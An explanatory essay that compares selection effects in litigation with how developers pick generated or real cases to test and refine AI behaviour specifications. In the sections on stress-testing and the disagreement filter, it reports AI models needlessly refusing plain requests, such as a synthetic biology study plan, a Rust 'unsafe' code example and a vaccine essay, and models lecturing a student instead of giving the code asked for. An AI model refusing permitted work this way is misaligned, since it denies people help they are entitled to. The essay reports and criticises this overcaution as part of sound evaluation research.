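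In New York, the average settlement was slightly lower than the average judgment. Economists usually assume that defendants in accident cases know more than plaintiffs. If so, defendants should settle the strong claims and fight the weak ones, which would make the average settlement higher than the average judgment. To compare the full range of sums as well as the averages, Helland and colleagues multiplied each award by 29 percent, the plaintiffs' overall chance of winning, and found that the scaled awards were distributed much like the settlements. Formal tests still showed a difference between the two distributions, which Helland and colleagues attribute mainly to settlements clustering at round sums such as $25,000 and $50,000.

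However, different kinds of disputes can produce similar average payments. A claim with a 90 percent chance of winning $100,000 is worth $90,000, and so is a claim with a 10 percent chance of winning $900,000. If the parties settled every claim of the first kind and tried every claim of the second, the average settlement would match the average judgment, even though judges would see only weak claims. The New York reports don't cover the merits of the claims, so they can't rule this out.

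Helland and colleagues consider the absence of selection one possible explanation of the data. In their model, the parties agree on the plaintiff's chance of winning and disagree only about the damages. Their errors in estimating damages and their litigation costs are proportional to the size of the claim, so a $10,000 claim is as likely to reach trial as a $1 million claim. But they also showed that more general versions of the usual models fit the data. For instance, the models' averages could match those in the data if defendants know more in some disputes and plaintiffs know more in others. The no-selection model requires fewer special assumptions, but it leaves out the disagreements about fault that Priest and Klein set out to explain.

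According to Klerman and Lee, Leandra Lederman found that disputes in the US tax court were more likely to go to trial when more money was at stake. Priest and Klein's condition for a trial predicts this if costs rise more slowly than stakes.

### How many disputes settle

In Laurence Ross's 1962 data on car insurance claims, only 4 percent of claims went to trial, but claimants gave up on another 32 percent and received nothing. Helland and colleagues suspect that the often-repeated figure that 95 percent of lawsuits settle comes from a misreading of these data.

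| Cases | Settled | Abandoned | Decided by a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross, all car insurance claims | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Ross, claims that became lawsuits | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| New York, all cases | 84% | 13% | 1% |
| New York, cases that became lawsuits | 91% | 6% | 2% |

(The New York rows add up to slightly less than 100 percent because of rounding and because some reports do not record the outcome.)

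The estimate that two-thirds of American lawsuits settle draws on a study by Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers, who found settlement rates of 57.7 and 71.6 percent in two federal districts. Judges ended about 13 percent of the cases on motions. The settlement rates are probably too high, because court records often don't show whether a plaintiff who withdrew a case had received any money. Eisenberg and Lanvers classed fewer than 1 percent of the cases as abandoned, a figure Helland and colleagues find unrealistic.

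In the bell-curve example from the section on trial models, as the parties' errors shrank, the win rate at trial moved closer to one half and a smaller share of disputes went to trial. The settlement rate therefore gives a rough idea of how close real litigation is to the fifty-percent limit.

| Standard deviation of the parties' errors | Share of disputes tried | Plaintiffs' win rate at trial |
|---|---|---|
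| 0.5 | About 7% | 31% |
| 0.2 | About 3% | 41% |
| 0.05 | About 0.7% | 48% |

If one American lawsuit in three ends without a settlement, American litigation is far from the bottom row. When the stakes are equal and settling saves one-third of the damages, the model can't produce that many failed settlements, because even a dispute exactly on the standard goes to trial only 22 percent of the time. Either settling saves less than Priest and Klein assumed, or something besides honest errors keeps parties from settling.

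A win rate of 30 percent therefore doesn't refute the model. The parties' estimates may be too inaccurate for the limit to apply, or the defendants may have more at stake. The fifty-percent bias hypothesis doesn't predict a win rate of 50 percent either, and no one can check it without knowing how courts would have decided the settled disputes.

New York's injury cases are a harder test for the model, because parties settled 98.5 percent of the cases that plaintiffs did not abandon. In the table above, a trial rate of 1.5 percent would correspond to a plaintiff win rate between 41 and 48 percent, but New York plaintiffs won only 29 percent of judgments. Helland and colleagues point out that unequal stakes could explain the difference. However, unless researchers can measure the stakes separately, they could explain any failed prediction this way, which makes the model hard to disprove.

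### Indirect tests

Eisenberg (1990), in *Testing the Selection Effect*, reanalysed earlier studies and rejected the prediction that plaintiffs win half of trials, but kept the idea that tried disputes are a selected group. He thought the fifty-percent prediction might hold for torts but not for civil litigation in general. Since then, the more informative studies have examined how the win rate changes with factors such as the share of cases that go to trial.

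Waldfogel (1993), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, compared trial rates and plaintiff win rates across judges and types of case. According to Klerman and Lee, he found the pattern that Priest and Klein's model predicts: plaintiffs won close to half of trials when about 10 percent of cases went to trial, but their win rate was often far from half when trials were more frequent.

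Waldfogel then used the trial rates and win rates to estimate the decision standard, the difference in stakes and the parties' uncertainty. Plaintiffs seemed to have more at stake in contract and property-rights cases, and defendants in tort cases. Tort verdicts were the hardest to predict. But these estimates depend on the model being right, and Gelbach's proof means that a version of Priest and Klein's model can reproduce almost any pair of trial and win rates. The pattern Waldfogel found is better evidence for the model than his estimates, because the data could have failed to fit the simple version.

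Priest and Klein had American courts in mind, so Chang and Hubbard (2018), in *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, tested the model on about half a million observations from civil courts in Taiwan. Fewer litigants there have lawyers, and Taiwan has no broad discovery, the American procedure that makes each side show its evidence to the other before trial. Parties settle less than 25 percent of cases. Chang and Hubbard found support for the prediction that plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50 percent as the trial rate approaches zero. They rejected the rival prediction that private information on one side would push the win rate away from 50 percent. They consider the results strongly suggestive but not conclusive. The results are not evidence against models in which both sides have some private information.

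Taiwan's low settlement rate is hard for the model to explain, though. When both sides make the same kind of random error, the plaintiff rates the claim more highly than the defendant does in only half of disputes. So if the stakes are equal and a trial costs more than a settlement, fewer than half of all disputes should go to trial. Unless Taiwanese plaintiffs withdraw a great many cases, something else must be preventing settlements. Chang and Hubbard suggest that people may be too optimistic about their own chances, which would make such disagreement more common than random errors alone would.

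Medieval litigants also went to trial more often than the simplest version of the model predicts, in two-thirds of the cases that prosecutors did not drop. Klerman suggests that settling may have cost them more than a trial, because few had lawyers and judges could fine them for settling. If so, they would have gone to trial unless they were pessimistic enough about the outcome. Some may also have failed to agree on a settlement amount, or been too poor to pay one.

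Evidence that unequal stakes affect win rates is weak. Daniel Kessler, Thomas Meites and Geoffrey Miller examined many types of case to see what explained departures from a win rate of one half. According to Klerman and Lee, the win rate was 3.8 percent lower when defendants had more at stake, but the difference could have arisen by chance (the p-value was between 5 and 10 percent). Most of the other explanations tested in the study did better, including private information, disputes about damages instead of liability, and lawyers whose interests differ from their clients'. Researchers seldom know the stakes in a particular lawsuit and have to guess them from the type of case, which may have hidden part of the effect.

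Peter Siegelman and John Donohue tested the claim that we can infer nothing about disputes from their win rates at trial. They reasoned that in a recession, dismissed workers have more trouble finding new jobs, so more of them will sue for discrimination even if their claims are weak. If selection were complete, the parties would settle the additional weak claims and the win rate at trial would stay the same, but it fell. Klerman and Lee know of no other direct test of this hypothesis, and the result supports their view that selection is only partial. But Siegelman and Donohue did not measure the quality of the claims, and a recession might also change how much employers are willing to pay to settle.

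In an experiment, the researcher can set the strength of each claim and so knows it even when the parties settle. Thomas (1995), in *The Trial Selection Hypothesis without the 50 Percent Rule*, used this method to test the steps in Priest and Klein's argument. As Priest and Klein predicted, disputes close to the decision standard were more likely to go to trial. But Thomas found no evidence that making the parties' estimates more accurate changed which disputes went to trial. The most important influences were how close the dispute was to the standard and how far apart the two sides' estimates were.

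This separates two claims that court records usually mix together. Close disputes can be overrepresented at trial even if the range of disputes that go to trial does not narrow as predictions improve. But without that narrowing, there is no reason to expect the win rate to approach one half. Thomas suggests that trials happen when lawyers' estimates are unusually far off. If lawyers tend to make the same mistake in one type of dispute, the win rate for that type will differ from the rates for other types. His results may not carry over fully to real lawsuits, where people have more money at stake and more time to bargain.

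Tried disputes therefore usually differ from settled ones, but not always in the same direction. Malpractice trials include a disproportionate number of weak claims, the medieval trials lie between the dropped cases and the settled ones, and the New York payments show no clear difference. To correct for selection, a court would have to know which pattern applied to its own cases.

### The economic loss rule

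The claim that litigation improves legal rules has had far fewer tests than the claim that disputes are selected for trial. The 461 construction decisions that Niblett and colleagues studied date from 1970 to 2005 and all concern a single rule. (A 2008 draft by Niblett and colleagues counted 465.)

Under the economic loss rule, a person can't sue in tort over a purely financial loss. If a builder installs windows badly and they let in the rain, the owner can't sue in tort for the cost of refitting them, but can sue in tort if the rain also ruins the furniture. Either way, the owner may have a claim for breach of contract. Niblett and colleagues think the rule is probably efficient in construction, because owners and builders can agree in advance who will pay for bad work and know their business better than a judge does. In all but 11 of the cases, the two sides had a contract or could have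 had one.

People disagree about which version of the rule is efficient, so Niblett and colleagues tested more than one. The strict version allows no exceptions, and the middle version allows only those that most states recognise, such as fraud and damage to other property. The law did not converge on either version, or on any other. Courts moved somewhat towards agreement in the first twenty-five years, but over the last decade they increasingly created exceptions that few other states accepted. For example, some held that a builder owes the owner a duty of care apart from their contract. Over time, some states applied the rule more often and others less often, and courts reached opposite results in cases that looked nearly identical.

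The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that litigation steadily removes bad rules. The two-rule model, in which courts decide by coin toss, fits them better. But the economic loss rule involves a disputed boundary between contract and tort. Niblett and colleagues expect courts to agree sooner about less controversial rules, so one contested doctrine can't show how the common law usually develops.

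Niblett and colleagues also considered whether selection could have produced their results. They argue that it could not, because they read each court's rule in its opinion instead of inferring it from how often plaintiffs won. This avoids the best-known selection problem, since an opinion states the rule accurately even if the case was unusual. But selection may still have affected the trend. Once a state's courts apply the rule firmly, owners with ordinary claims have little reason to appeal, and most of those who still do will have a new argument for an exception. Exceptions could then become more common in appeal decisions even while most disputes under the rule became routine. Niblett and colleagues did find that the claims plaintiffs chose to make influenced the law, as did the parties' economic power and federal decisions that did not bind the state courts.

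Selection could also make the law differ between states if judges who sympathise with plaintiffs get more cases, as in Fon and Parisi's model. Niblett and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that it does not support the idea that the law becomes efficient, because the differences would come from judges' politics rather than from an exception making more sense in some states than in others.

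### Courts that choose their own cases

The US Supreme Court gives full opinions in very few of the cases that reach it, about 1 percent in the 2003 term. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram, also takes only a small share of the disputes it could review. Even if either body overturns most of the decisions it reviews, that doesn't show that most of the decisions it could have reviewed were wrong.

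Suppose lower courts decide 10,000 cases and get 500 of them wrong. A supreme court hears 100 cases that look wrongly decided and reverses 70. Its reversal rate is 70 percent, although the lower courts' error rate is only 5 percent. The supreme court might have heard and reversed the same number of cases if the lower courts had made 1,000 mistakes. The reversals show only that it considered at least 70 decisions wrong. To estimate the total, it would have to review a random sample of the cases it turned down.

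The reversal rate can also depend on which of two similar cases the court picks. If one lower court rules that shops must pay for 15-minute puddles and another rules that they need not, the supreme court may take a case from either court to settle the question. It will uphold the decision if it picks the case from the court it agrees with and reverse it if it picks the other, but the resulting rule is the same. The reversal rate might therefore rise because the judges changed how they pick cases, even if the quality of lower-court decisions stayed the same.

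Users make the first selection of cases for the Oversight Board, because those who accept that a post broke the rules, or don't bother to appeal, never bring it a dispute. The Board then chooses among the remaining disputes, and it may prefer those that raise a new question or affect many people. A high reversal rate in these cases is a good reason to look for similar mistakes elsewhere, but it can't be used to estimate how often Meta's moderators are wrong.

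## How generated cases are chosen and how they differ from ordinary use

Meta's Oversight Board can choose only among the disputes that users or Meta bring to it, but a developer who wants rulings for an AI system can have a language model write as many candidate cases as they like. The model may write situations that seldom come up in ordinary use, and the rule for selecting cases may then keep the least typical of them. A procedure from 2023 started with real questions and was meant to end with clear precedents, while one from 2025 was designed to find conflict at almost every step.

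### Variations on real questions

The 2023 procedure is the University of Washington design that Caputo criticised for giving experts the first say. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a way to collect judged cases that an AI system could consult as precedents, alongside written principles. OpenAI supported the work through its "Democratic Inputs to AI" grant programme. The team tested the procedure on legal advice, the kind of help the shopper wants with the supermarket's $800 offer.

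The team began with 33 hand-picked questions, which it called seed cases. Many came from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum where people describe their legal troubles. According to the University of Washington project page, the others came from case studies and court cases that a practising attorney on the team knew. In one seed case, someone has let a man stay in their apartment as a favour, and he now refuses to leave and has hit them. In another, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of players sells the players' data and wants a legal strategy.

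These questions are more realistic than most of what a model would invent, but they have already been selected in several ways. People probably don't post questions that a quick search would answer, and court cases include only the disputes that made it from an injury to a judgment. The team also wanted questions in which many values, sometimes conflicting ones, affect which answer is appropriate, which would have excluded a shopper's question about where to find a claim form.

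In August 2023, 20 legal experts from the United States and Britain, two of them law students, discussed the seeds in six online workshops. They considered five kinds of answer, including a refusal with advice to see a professional, general advice, and a specific answer citing laws. They said which kinds they would be happy for a member of the public to receive, and which facts their opinion depended on. For the game company, those facts included where it operates, whether children play its games, and whether its advertisers also collect data.

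GPT-4 then rewrote the seeds, varying one of these facts at a time. When the team asked for three versions that varied the advertisers' conduct, GPT-4 kept the rest of the story nearly the same. In one version the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect data but keep it to themselves, and in the third they share it with the company.

If the people ruling on the cases approve a specific answer in the first version and reject it in the third, the advertisers' conduct very likely changed their minds. Judges can rarely isolate a fact this way because, as Sunstein pointed out, two ordinary precedents differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference mattered. But the procedure doesn't account for how common each question is. If the experts name six important facts for the game company and two for the unwanted guest, and GPT-4 writes three versions for each fact, the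 repository will hold 18 variants of a question that few people will ever ask and only six of one that must be far more common.

In the last step, crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, see randomly assigned cases with five possible answers to each. They rate from 1 to 5 how appropriate each answer is and how likely it is to harm them or anyone else who asks the same question. They can also fix cases in which GPT-4 wrote nonsense. Feng and colleagues note that some generated cases may still make weak precedents because people take no firm stance on them or because the cases leave out key details.

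A filter like this would tend to remove boundary cases. Many people will have no firm opinion on whether a shop should pay for a puddle left for twenty minutes, so that case will drop out. Nearly everyone will have one about a puddle left for three hours, so that case will stay. This is the opposite of the selection that Priest and Klein expected in the courts. But a boundary case could still survive if half the raters firmly said yes and the other half firmly said no, so the filter's effect depends heavily on how the team would measure firmness. According to the University of Washington page, the team was still working out its criteria for a good set of cases.

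The Polis exercise behind Anthropic's experimental constitution also favoured agreement. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) reports that people submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes, and that the constitution included statements that reached a threshold of consensus within the opinion groups that emerged. However, participants voted on general principles, so the exercise produced no rulings on cases.

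Two members of the Washington team also tested precedents that no model had written. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, used real disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong, and comments that moderators had removed or left up. They had 156 crowd workers judge new cases from the same sources, some using similar past decisions and others using written rules. Workers with the past decisions matched the community's verdict about 10 percentage points more often, and a language model gained more than 20 points in the same way. This is encouraging for guiding judgments with rulings, but because the precedents and the new cases came from the same forums, the experiment doesn't show how well rulings work when precedents are chosen differently from the cases they will govern.

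### Conflicts made to order

Feng and colleagues wanted precedents that people could agree on, but someone trying to find faults in a behaviour specification has a reason to look for disagreement. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for it on a very large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They suggest that developers use the scenarios they found to clarify their specifications, which would give those scenarios much the same influence as precedents, even though the study did not collect rulings.

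The scenarios were produced in several steps from a list of 3,307 values that *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) had extracted from real conversations with Claude. The values include "helpfulness", "filial piety" and "national security".

| Step | What remains |
|---|---|
| Draw pairs of values at random | 150,000 pairs |
| Write a question that sets the two values against each other, and two slanted versions of it | About 450,000 questions |
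| Drop refusals and incomplete texts | Over 410,000 |
| Keep the questions on which 12 models strongly disagree | Over 70,000 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 43,960 |

Zhang and colleagues added the slanted versions because the first questions were often too mild. For the pair "efficiency" and "patient wellbeing", a model might write a question from a shopper who wonders whether to accept $800 now or wait until her wrist has healed. The researchers then told the model to make the question lean "extremely" towards one of the values. The shopper might now demand a one-line answer telling her to take the money, with no mention of her wrist. In one of their real examples, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. As a result, about two-thirds of the scenarios come from users who push hard for one side.

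Zhang and colleagues used three models to write the questions, since each had its own style and topics it wrote about most often. They ran all three in a mode that lets a model reason at length before it answers, because they found that this produced more difficult questions. This means they were selecting for difficulty before they discarded any questions.

The models also refused to write some questions, and these refusals, together with incomplete texts, removed up to 40,000 scenarios, or about 9 percent. Zhang and colleagues say that serious biological and chemical risks are underrepresented because safety measures blocked many requests. A case set made this way will have few cases in some of the areas where a wrong answer could do the most harm.

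To find disagreement, they collected answers from twelve models, five made by Anthropic, five by OpenAI, one by Google and one by xAI. For each question, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 for one that strongly opposes the first value to 6 for one that strongly favours it, and did the same for the second value. A model then matched the twelve answers to these descriptions. The disagreement score is

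D = max(s₁, s₂)

where s₁ is the standard deviation of the twelve scores for the first value, and s₂ is the same for the second. A question counts as one of high disagreement if D is at least 1.5. Like the condition for a trial in Priest and Klein's model, this lets a case through only if opinions about it are far enough apart.

The threshold favours questions that divide the models evenly. If the models form two camps and everyone within a camp gets the same score, the gap between the camps has to be at least this large:

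| Size of the two camps | Smallest gap that reaches 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 3 points |
| 3 and 9 | 4 points |
| 2 and 10 | 5 points |
| 1 and 11 | 6 points |

If six models tell the shopper to take the money and score 5 for efficiency, while the other six urge her to wait and score 2, her question is kept. If only one model disagrees, the question is kept only if that model scores at the opposite end of the scale from all the others. Since ten of the twelve models come from two companies, an even split may also reflect a difference between the companies' styles. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude models more often stress ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models more often stress efficiency. A question where those two values conflict could pass the filter for that reason alone, even if a thoughtful person would find it easy.

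The selected questions also depend on which models vote. After duplicates were removed, 26,295 questions divided OpenAI's five models, 20,790 divided Anthropic's five, and 9,245 divided Claude 4 Opus from Claude 4 Sonnet. A developer who repeated the procedure with newer models would get a different set, even if the specification and the users stayed the same.

The last step removes near-duplicates. A program turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings lie close together. It then picks questions one at a time, favoring those that are far from all the questions already picked and those with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues chose this method because it is sure to include outliers. If 500 people ask nearly the same thing and one person asks something bizarre, the final set may contain one question of each kind. This is a sensible way to cover as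 many situations as possible, but it removes whatever information the pool still held about how often each one occurs.

### How the filter changes the results

Zhang and colleagues measured how this selection affects an evaluation. They took 1,000 random questions from the whole pool, 1,000 that divided all twelve models, and 1,000 that divided OpenAI's models. Three AI judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then read the OpenAI Model Spec, the company's behaviour specification, and decided by majority whether the answers from OpenAI's five models complied with it. In the table, an answer fails if the judges found it non-compliant or couldn't tell.

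| | Random generated questions | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The models and the specification are the same in every column. Someone who saw only the last column would think that at least one of OpenAI's models breaks the rules in almost every conversation. Some of the increase was inevitable, because five answers that differ widely are more likely to include an unacceptable one.

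The bottom row is more informative because it shows that it became almost five times as common for all five answers to fail. Under a clear specification, this should have become rarer, since five very different answers should usually include an acceptable one. Zhang and colleagues read many of these questions and found that the specification itself was often at fault. In one, a user asked for information that could help either a legitimate researcher or someone with bad intentions. Models could not answer without breaking a safety rule, or refuse without breaking the instruction to assume the best about users. The selection works well for finding contradictions like this.

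Even the first column doesn't represent ordinary use. Its questions are random only in that nobody filtered them for disagreement. A model wrote every one of them to force a choice between two values, and in most of them the user pushes hard for one side. If most real requests are easier, OpenAI's models would all pass in more than 76.1 percent of them, but Zhang and colleagues did not run the same check on real conversations.

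The judges were also models, and each pair of them agreed on between 68 and 77 percent of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, was 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48 percent of the answers, compared with about 36 percent for each of the other two. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. o3 accepted the answer because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected to the omissions. The results also depended on the voting rule. Among the questions with the highest disagreement, all five models failed in 9.7 percent by majority vote, but in 49.4 percent if an objection from any judge was enough. The rise from column to column is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage. One of the judges, o3, was also among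 the five models tested and had written about a third of the questions.

The disagreement filter misses problems the models share. When a user asked for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, all of OpenAI's models refused. Zhang and colleagues think this breaks the specification's own rule that no topic is off limits, but because the models agreed, the filter would have discarded the question. There may be many such failures. If all five models fail on 1.1 percent of a pool of 410,000 questions, that is about 4,500 questions. Among the 26,295 questions that divided OpenAI's models, the shared failure rate is 5.1 percent, or only about 1,300 questions. Removing duplicates explains part of the difference, but even if it cut this group as sharply as it cut the larger one, more than half of the shared failures would lie outside the selected set. Callander and Clark's court faces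 a similar problem when an exception is hidden in an area of law that everyone thinks is clear.

The filter also catches questions that are not boundary cases. One user wanted a study plan for synthetic biology, and another wanted an example of "unsafe" code in the programming language Rust, where the word is a routine technical term. Some models refused these requests and others answered them. An informed person would see nothing wrong with either request, so the models disagreed only because some were mistaken. Rulings on such questions would probably do good by getting overcautious models to answer plain requests. A collection of high-disagreement scenarios therefore mixes real dilemmas, differences between companies and simple errors, and a developer who treats them all as hard cases will misread many.

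### What people ask chatbots

The generated questions differ from ordinary use mostly in how often each kind of question appears. Many look quite ordinary individually. In one that Zhang and colleagues print, a student asks for a few lines of code to sort a list of numbers, for an assignment due the next day. Three Claude models tried to teach the student instead.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published study of how common different kinds of request are in ordinary use. It used automatic classifiers to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. By the end of that period, practical guidance made up 29 percent of messages, and writing and seeking information made up about 24 percent each. Two-thirds of the writing requests were to edit, translate or otherwise rework text the user had supplied. Over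 the whole period, only 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, where one might expect many of the dilemmas to arise.

These categories describe a request's subject, which doesn't show whether the request involves a conflict of values. "Make this email more formal" could be about a thank-you note or a threat. Later studies have mostly kept the same categories. Another paper called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) studies conversations donated for research by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It sorts them by topic, language, purpose and whether the user is asking, doing or expressing something. According to the paper, the only population-scale descriptions of ChatGPT use are in the platforms' own terms. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses classifiers to label whether a message is for work and what the user wants from it.

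The study by Chatterji and colleagues also has a selection effect. It excludes users under 18, logged-out users, users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, deleted conversations and banned accounts. People probably delete delicate conversations more often than ordinary ones, and many banned users must have made requests that weren't allowed. The study therefore probably undercounts difficult requests, though it's hard to say by how much.

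Ordinary use also varies over time and between products. Writing fell from 36 to 24 percent of ChatGPT messages in a year, while seeking information rose from 14 to 24 percent. Programming accounted for 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages, but Chatterji and colleagues cite a study in which it made up a third of work-related conversations with Claude. A set of cases that matched how people used one chatbot in 2024 could be a poor match for how they used another, or for how they used the same one a year later.

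The study by Huang and colleagues comes closer to measuring conflict. They started with 700,000 conversations people had with Claude during one week in February 2025 and kept the 44 percent in which the answer depended more on interpretation than on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model most of these people had used, then listed the values in each conversation and classified how Claude had responded to the user's values. For 1,000 typical conversations, their percentages give these numbers.

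| Claude's response | Conversations out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Mostly factual, left out of the analysis | 560 |
| Supported the user's values | 188 |
| Acknowledged them neutrally | 42 |
| Reframed them | 29 |
| Mildly resisted them | 11 |
| Strongly resisted them | 13 |
| Found no values to respond to | 157 |

Claude resisted the user in only about 24 of every 1,000 conversations, or about 53 including those in which it suggested another way of looking at the matter. Every scenario in Zhang and colleagues' pool contains a conflict of values by design, but resistance is not the same as a conflict of values. Strong resistance mostly occurred when users wanted help with something like hacking, where refusal is often the obvious response. Values can also conflict without any resistance. Huang and colleagues begin with a student who asks for career advice, where the assistant has to weigh money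 against fulfilment and the family's expectations. Claude might answer warmly, and the conversation would count as support. The share of real conversations with a conflict of values could therefore be a few percent or considerably more. To find out, someone could give a random sample of real conversations to the same twelve models and count how many reach a disagreement score of 1.5.

In the conversations that Huang and colleagues analysed, Claude expressed "helpfulness" in 23.4 percent and "professionalism" in 22.9 percent, while three-quarters of the 3,307 values each appeared less than 0.04 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues drew their pairs at random from this list. If every value was equally likely to be drawn, "filial piety" came up as often as "helpfulness", in about 91 of the 150,000 pairs, and about 94 percent of the pairs contained at least one of the rare values. The comparison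 is limited because a model can also be helpful in a scenario about filial piety, but it does show that the scenarios are mostly about considerations that seldom come up in real conversations, even though every value on the list came from one.

### Hard cases from real conversations

A developer can also search real user requests for cases that cause disagreement. He et al. took their scenarios from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between a chatbot and users who had agreed to share them. They kept about 166,000 English conversations of medium length and randomly set aside 5,000 of these for testing. They rephrased 56 principles from Claude's constitution as rules and asked five open models whether the chatbot's replies obeyed them.

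The models disagreed surprisingly often. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model dissented in more than 85 percent. Nobody had designed these conversations to be difficult, so the disagreement probably comes from the rules. It's unclear, for example, whether a correct spreadsheet formula indicates a desire for humanity's benefit. A developer can therefore sometimes find vague rules using ordinary cases, and the same case can be hard to judge under one rule and easy under another. These rates aren't comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, who required much wider disagreement than one dissenter.

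He and colleagues then tried to repair some rules with the help of hard cases. One model judged each conversation twelve times, each time with a different method of interpretation borrowed from the law, such as reading a rule narrowly or broadly. They measured the disagreement among the twelve verdicts by their entropy,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of verdicts that say the reply obeyed the rule. H is 0 when all twelve agree and 1 when they split evenly. For each of the five most disputed rules, He and colleagues selected 40 conversations with an entropy of at least 0.9, which means that at least four of the twelve verdicts went against the majority. A language model reworded the rule until the disagreement in such conversations fell. Finally, they tested the new wording on the 5,000 random conversations.

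| The reply must, in the original rule | Average entropy before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, independence, reputation, family and property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

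He and colleagues found that a few dozen cases, picked because they caused disagreement, made the rules more consistent in conversations that nobody had picked for difficulty. This is good evidence that choosing cases this way need not make a rule work worse elsewhere. It helped that the hard cases and the test cases came from the same pool of real requests, and that the researchers could check the result on a random sample, which few courts can do.

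But rules have purposes other than consistency. The first rule originally required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture, and the new version only forbids it to "promote or condone" torture. (The paper's discussion reverses the order of the two versions, but its lists of rules show which came first.) A reply about a spreadsheet clearly satisfies the new rule, but it was doubtful whether it satisfied the old one, so it is unsurprising that the verdicts now agree. Seven people compared the old and new versions, and most saw no substantial change of meaning in the revisions that He and colleagues selected. Still, a model that says nothing when a user praises torture might obey the new rule and break the old one. Such conversations are so rare that they would hardly affect the average over 5,000 random ones.

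## Where the litigation models fit generated cases

The disagreement filter that Zhang and colleagues applied to their generated questions resembles the condition for a trial in Priest and Klein's model. If the resemblance holds, rulings on such cases should show some of the skews that the litigation models predict. Caputo compares precedents with training data, but he discusses how judges and models decide cases more than how the cases are selected. Extending his comparison to selection is an inference, supported by calculations from simple models and not by measurements of an AI system.

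### Matching the parts

| Litigation | Generated cases | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| All disputes | All situations an AI system could meet | Loose: a model invents the candidates |
| The parties' estimates of the verdict | The answers of several models | Loose: the models answer the question, they don't predict a ruling |
| The trial condition, Pp − Pd > (C − S)/J | A disagreement threshold, such as D ≥ 1.5 | Close in form |
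| The decision standard | The point at which human rulings flip | Close, if the people who rule mostly agree |
| Settling or dropping a dispute | Discarding a candidate | Poor |

The parties to a lawsuit try to predict what a court will do, but the twelve models in the stress test answered each question without being asked to predict how people would rule. Their disagreement shows that models behave differently, which is only indirect evidence that people would find the case hard.

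Disagreements over generated cases also have a different source. In Priest and Klein's model, the shopper and the supermarket know the twenty-minute standard but misjudge the age of the puddle. A generated case states its facts, so AI models that disagree about it probably disagree about where the standard is. The formulas apply to both kinds of disagreement because they use only the distance between the case and the standard, but an AI model with the wrong standard will repeat its mistake in case after case.

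Zhang and colleagues relate their filter to query by committee, a machine-learning method in which several models vote on examples and a person labels the ones the models disagree on. Engineers choose those examples because labels are most informative where the models are uncertain. Litigants produce a similar selection unintentionally, by going to court when they can't agree on a settlement amount.

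### Two judges and one standard

Suppose every request for legal advice has a score from 0 to 100 for the harm that a wrong answer could do. People think an AI system should answer directly if the score is below 50 and otherwise send the user to a lawyer, so the standard is 50. Two models judge each request. Each model's estimate is the true score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the two errors are independent. The developer asks people for a ruling only if the models' verdicts differ.

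Let p be the chance that a judge votes for a direct answer. The judges differ if the first votes for it and the second against, or the reverse, so the chance that the developer keeps the case is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

For a request that scores exactly 50, p is one half and the developer keeps it 50 percent of the time. The chance falls to 27 percent at 48 or 52, one standard deviation of error away, then to 4 percent at two deviations and 0.3 percent at three. In Priest and Klein's model, a dispute exactly on the standard goes to trial only about 22 percent of the time. One reason for the difference is that a trial happens only if the plaintiff is the more optimistic side, whereas the developer keeps a case whichever judge votes for the direct answer.

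Suppose the scores of all requests follow a bell curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. A direct answer is right for 84 percent of them. The developer keeps about 5 percent of the requests, and a direct answer is right for only 57 percent of those. A request with the average score of 40 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being kept.

If people set a stricter standard of 45 and the judges followed it, a direct answer would be right for 69 percent of all requests and 54 percent of the kept cases. A 15-point change in ordinary use would therefore appear as a 3-point change in the rulings. As the judges' errors shrink, the verdicts in the case set approach an even split whatever the standard is, so their proportions are a poor measure of how permissive it is.

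Klerman and Lee's point that selection in the courts is only partial applies here too. If the judges' errors had a standard deviation of 5 points, the share of rulings for a direct answer would be 66 percent under the first standard and 58 percent under the stricter one. The proportions would then give some information about the standard, though they would still make the AI system's ordinary work look much more contentious than it is.

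With more than two judges, the result depends on how much disagreement the developer demands.

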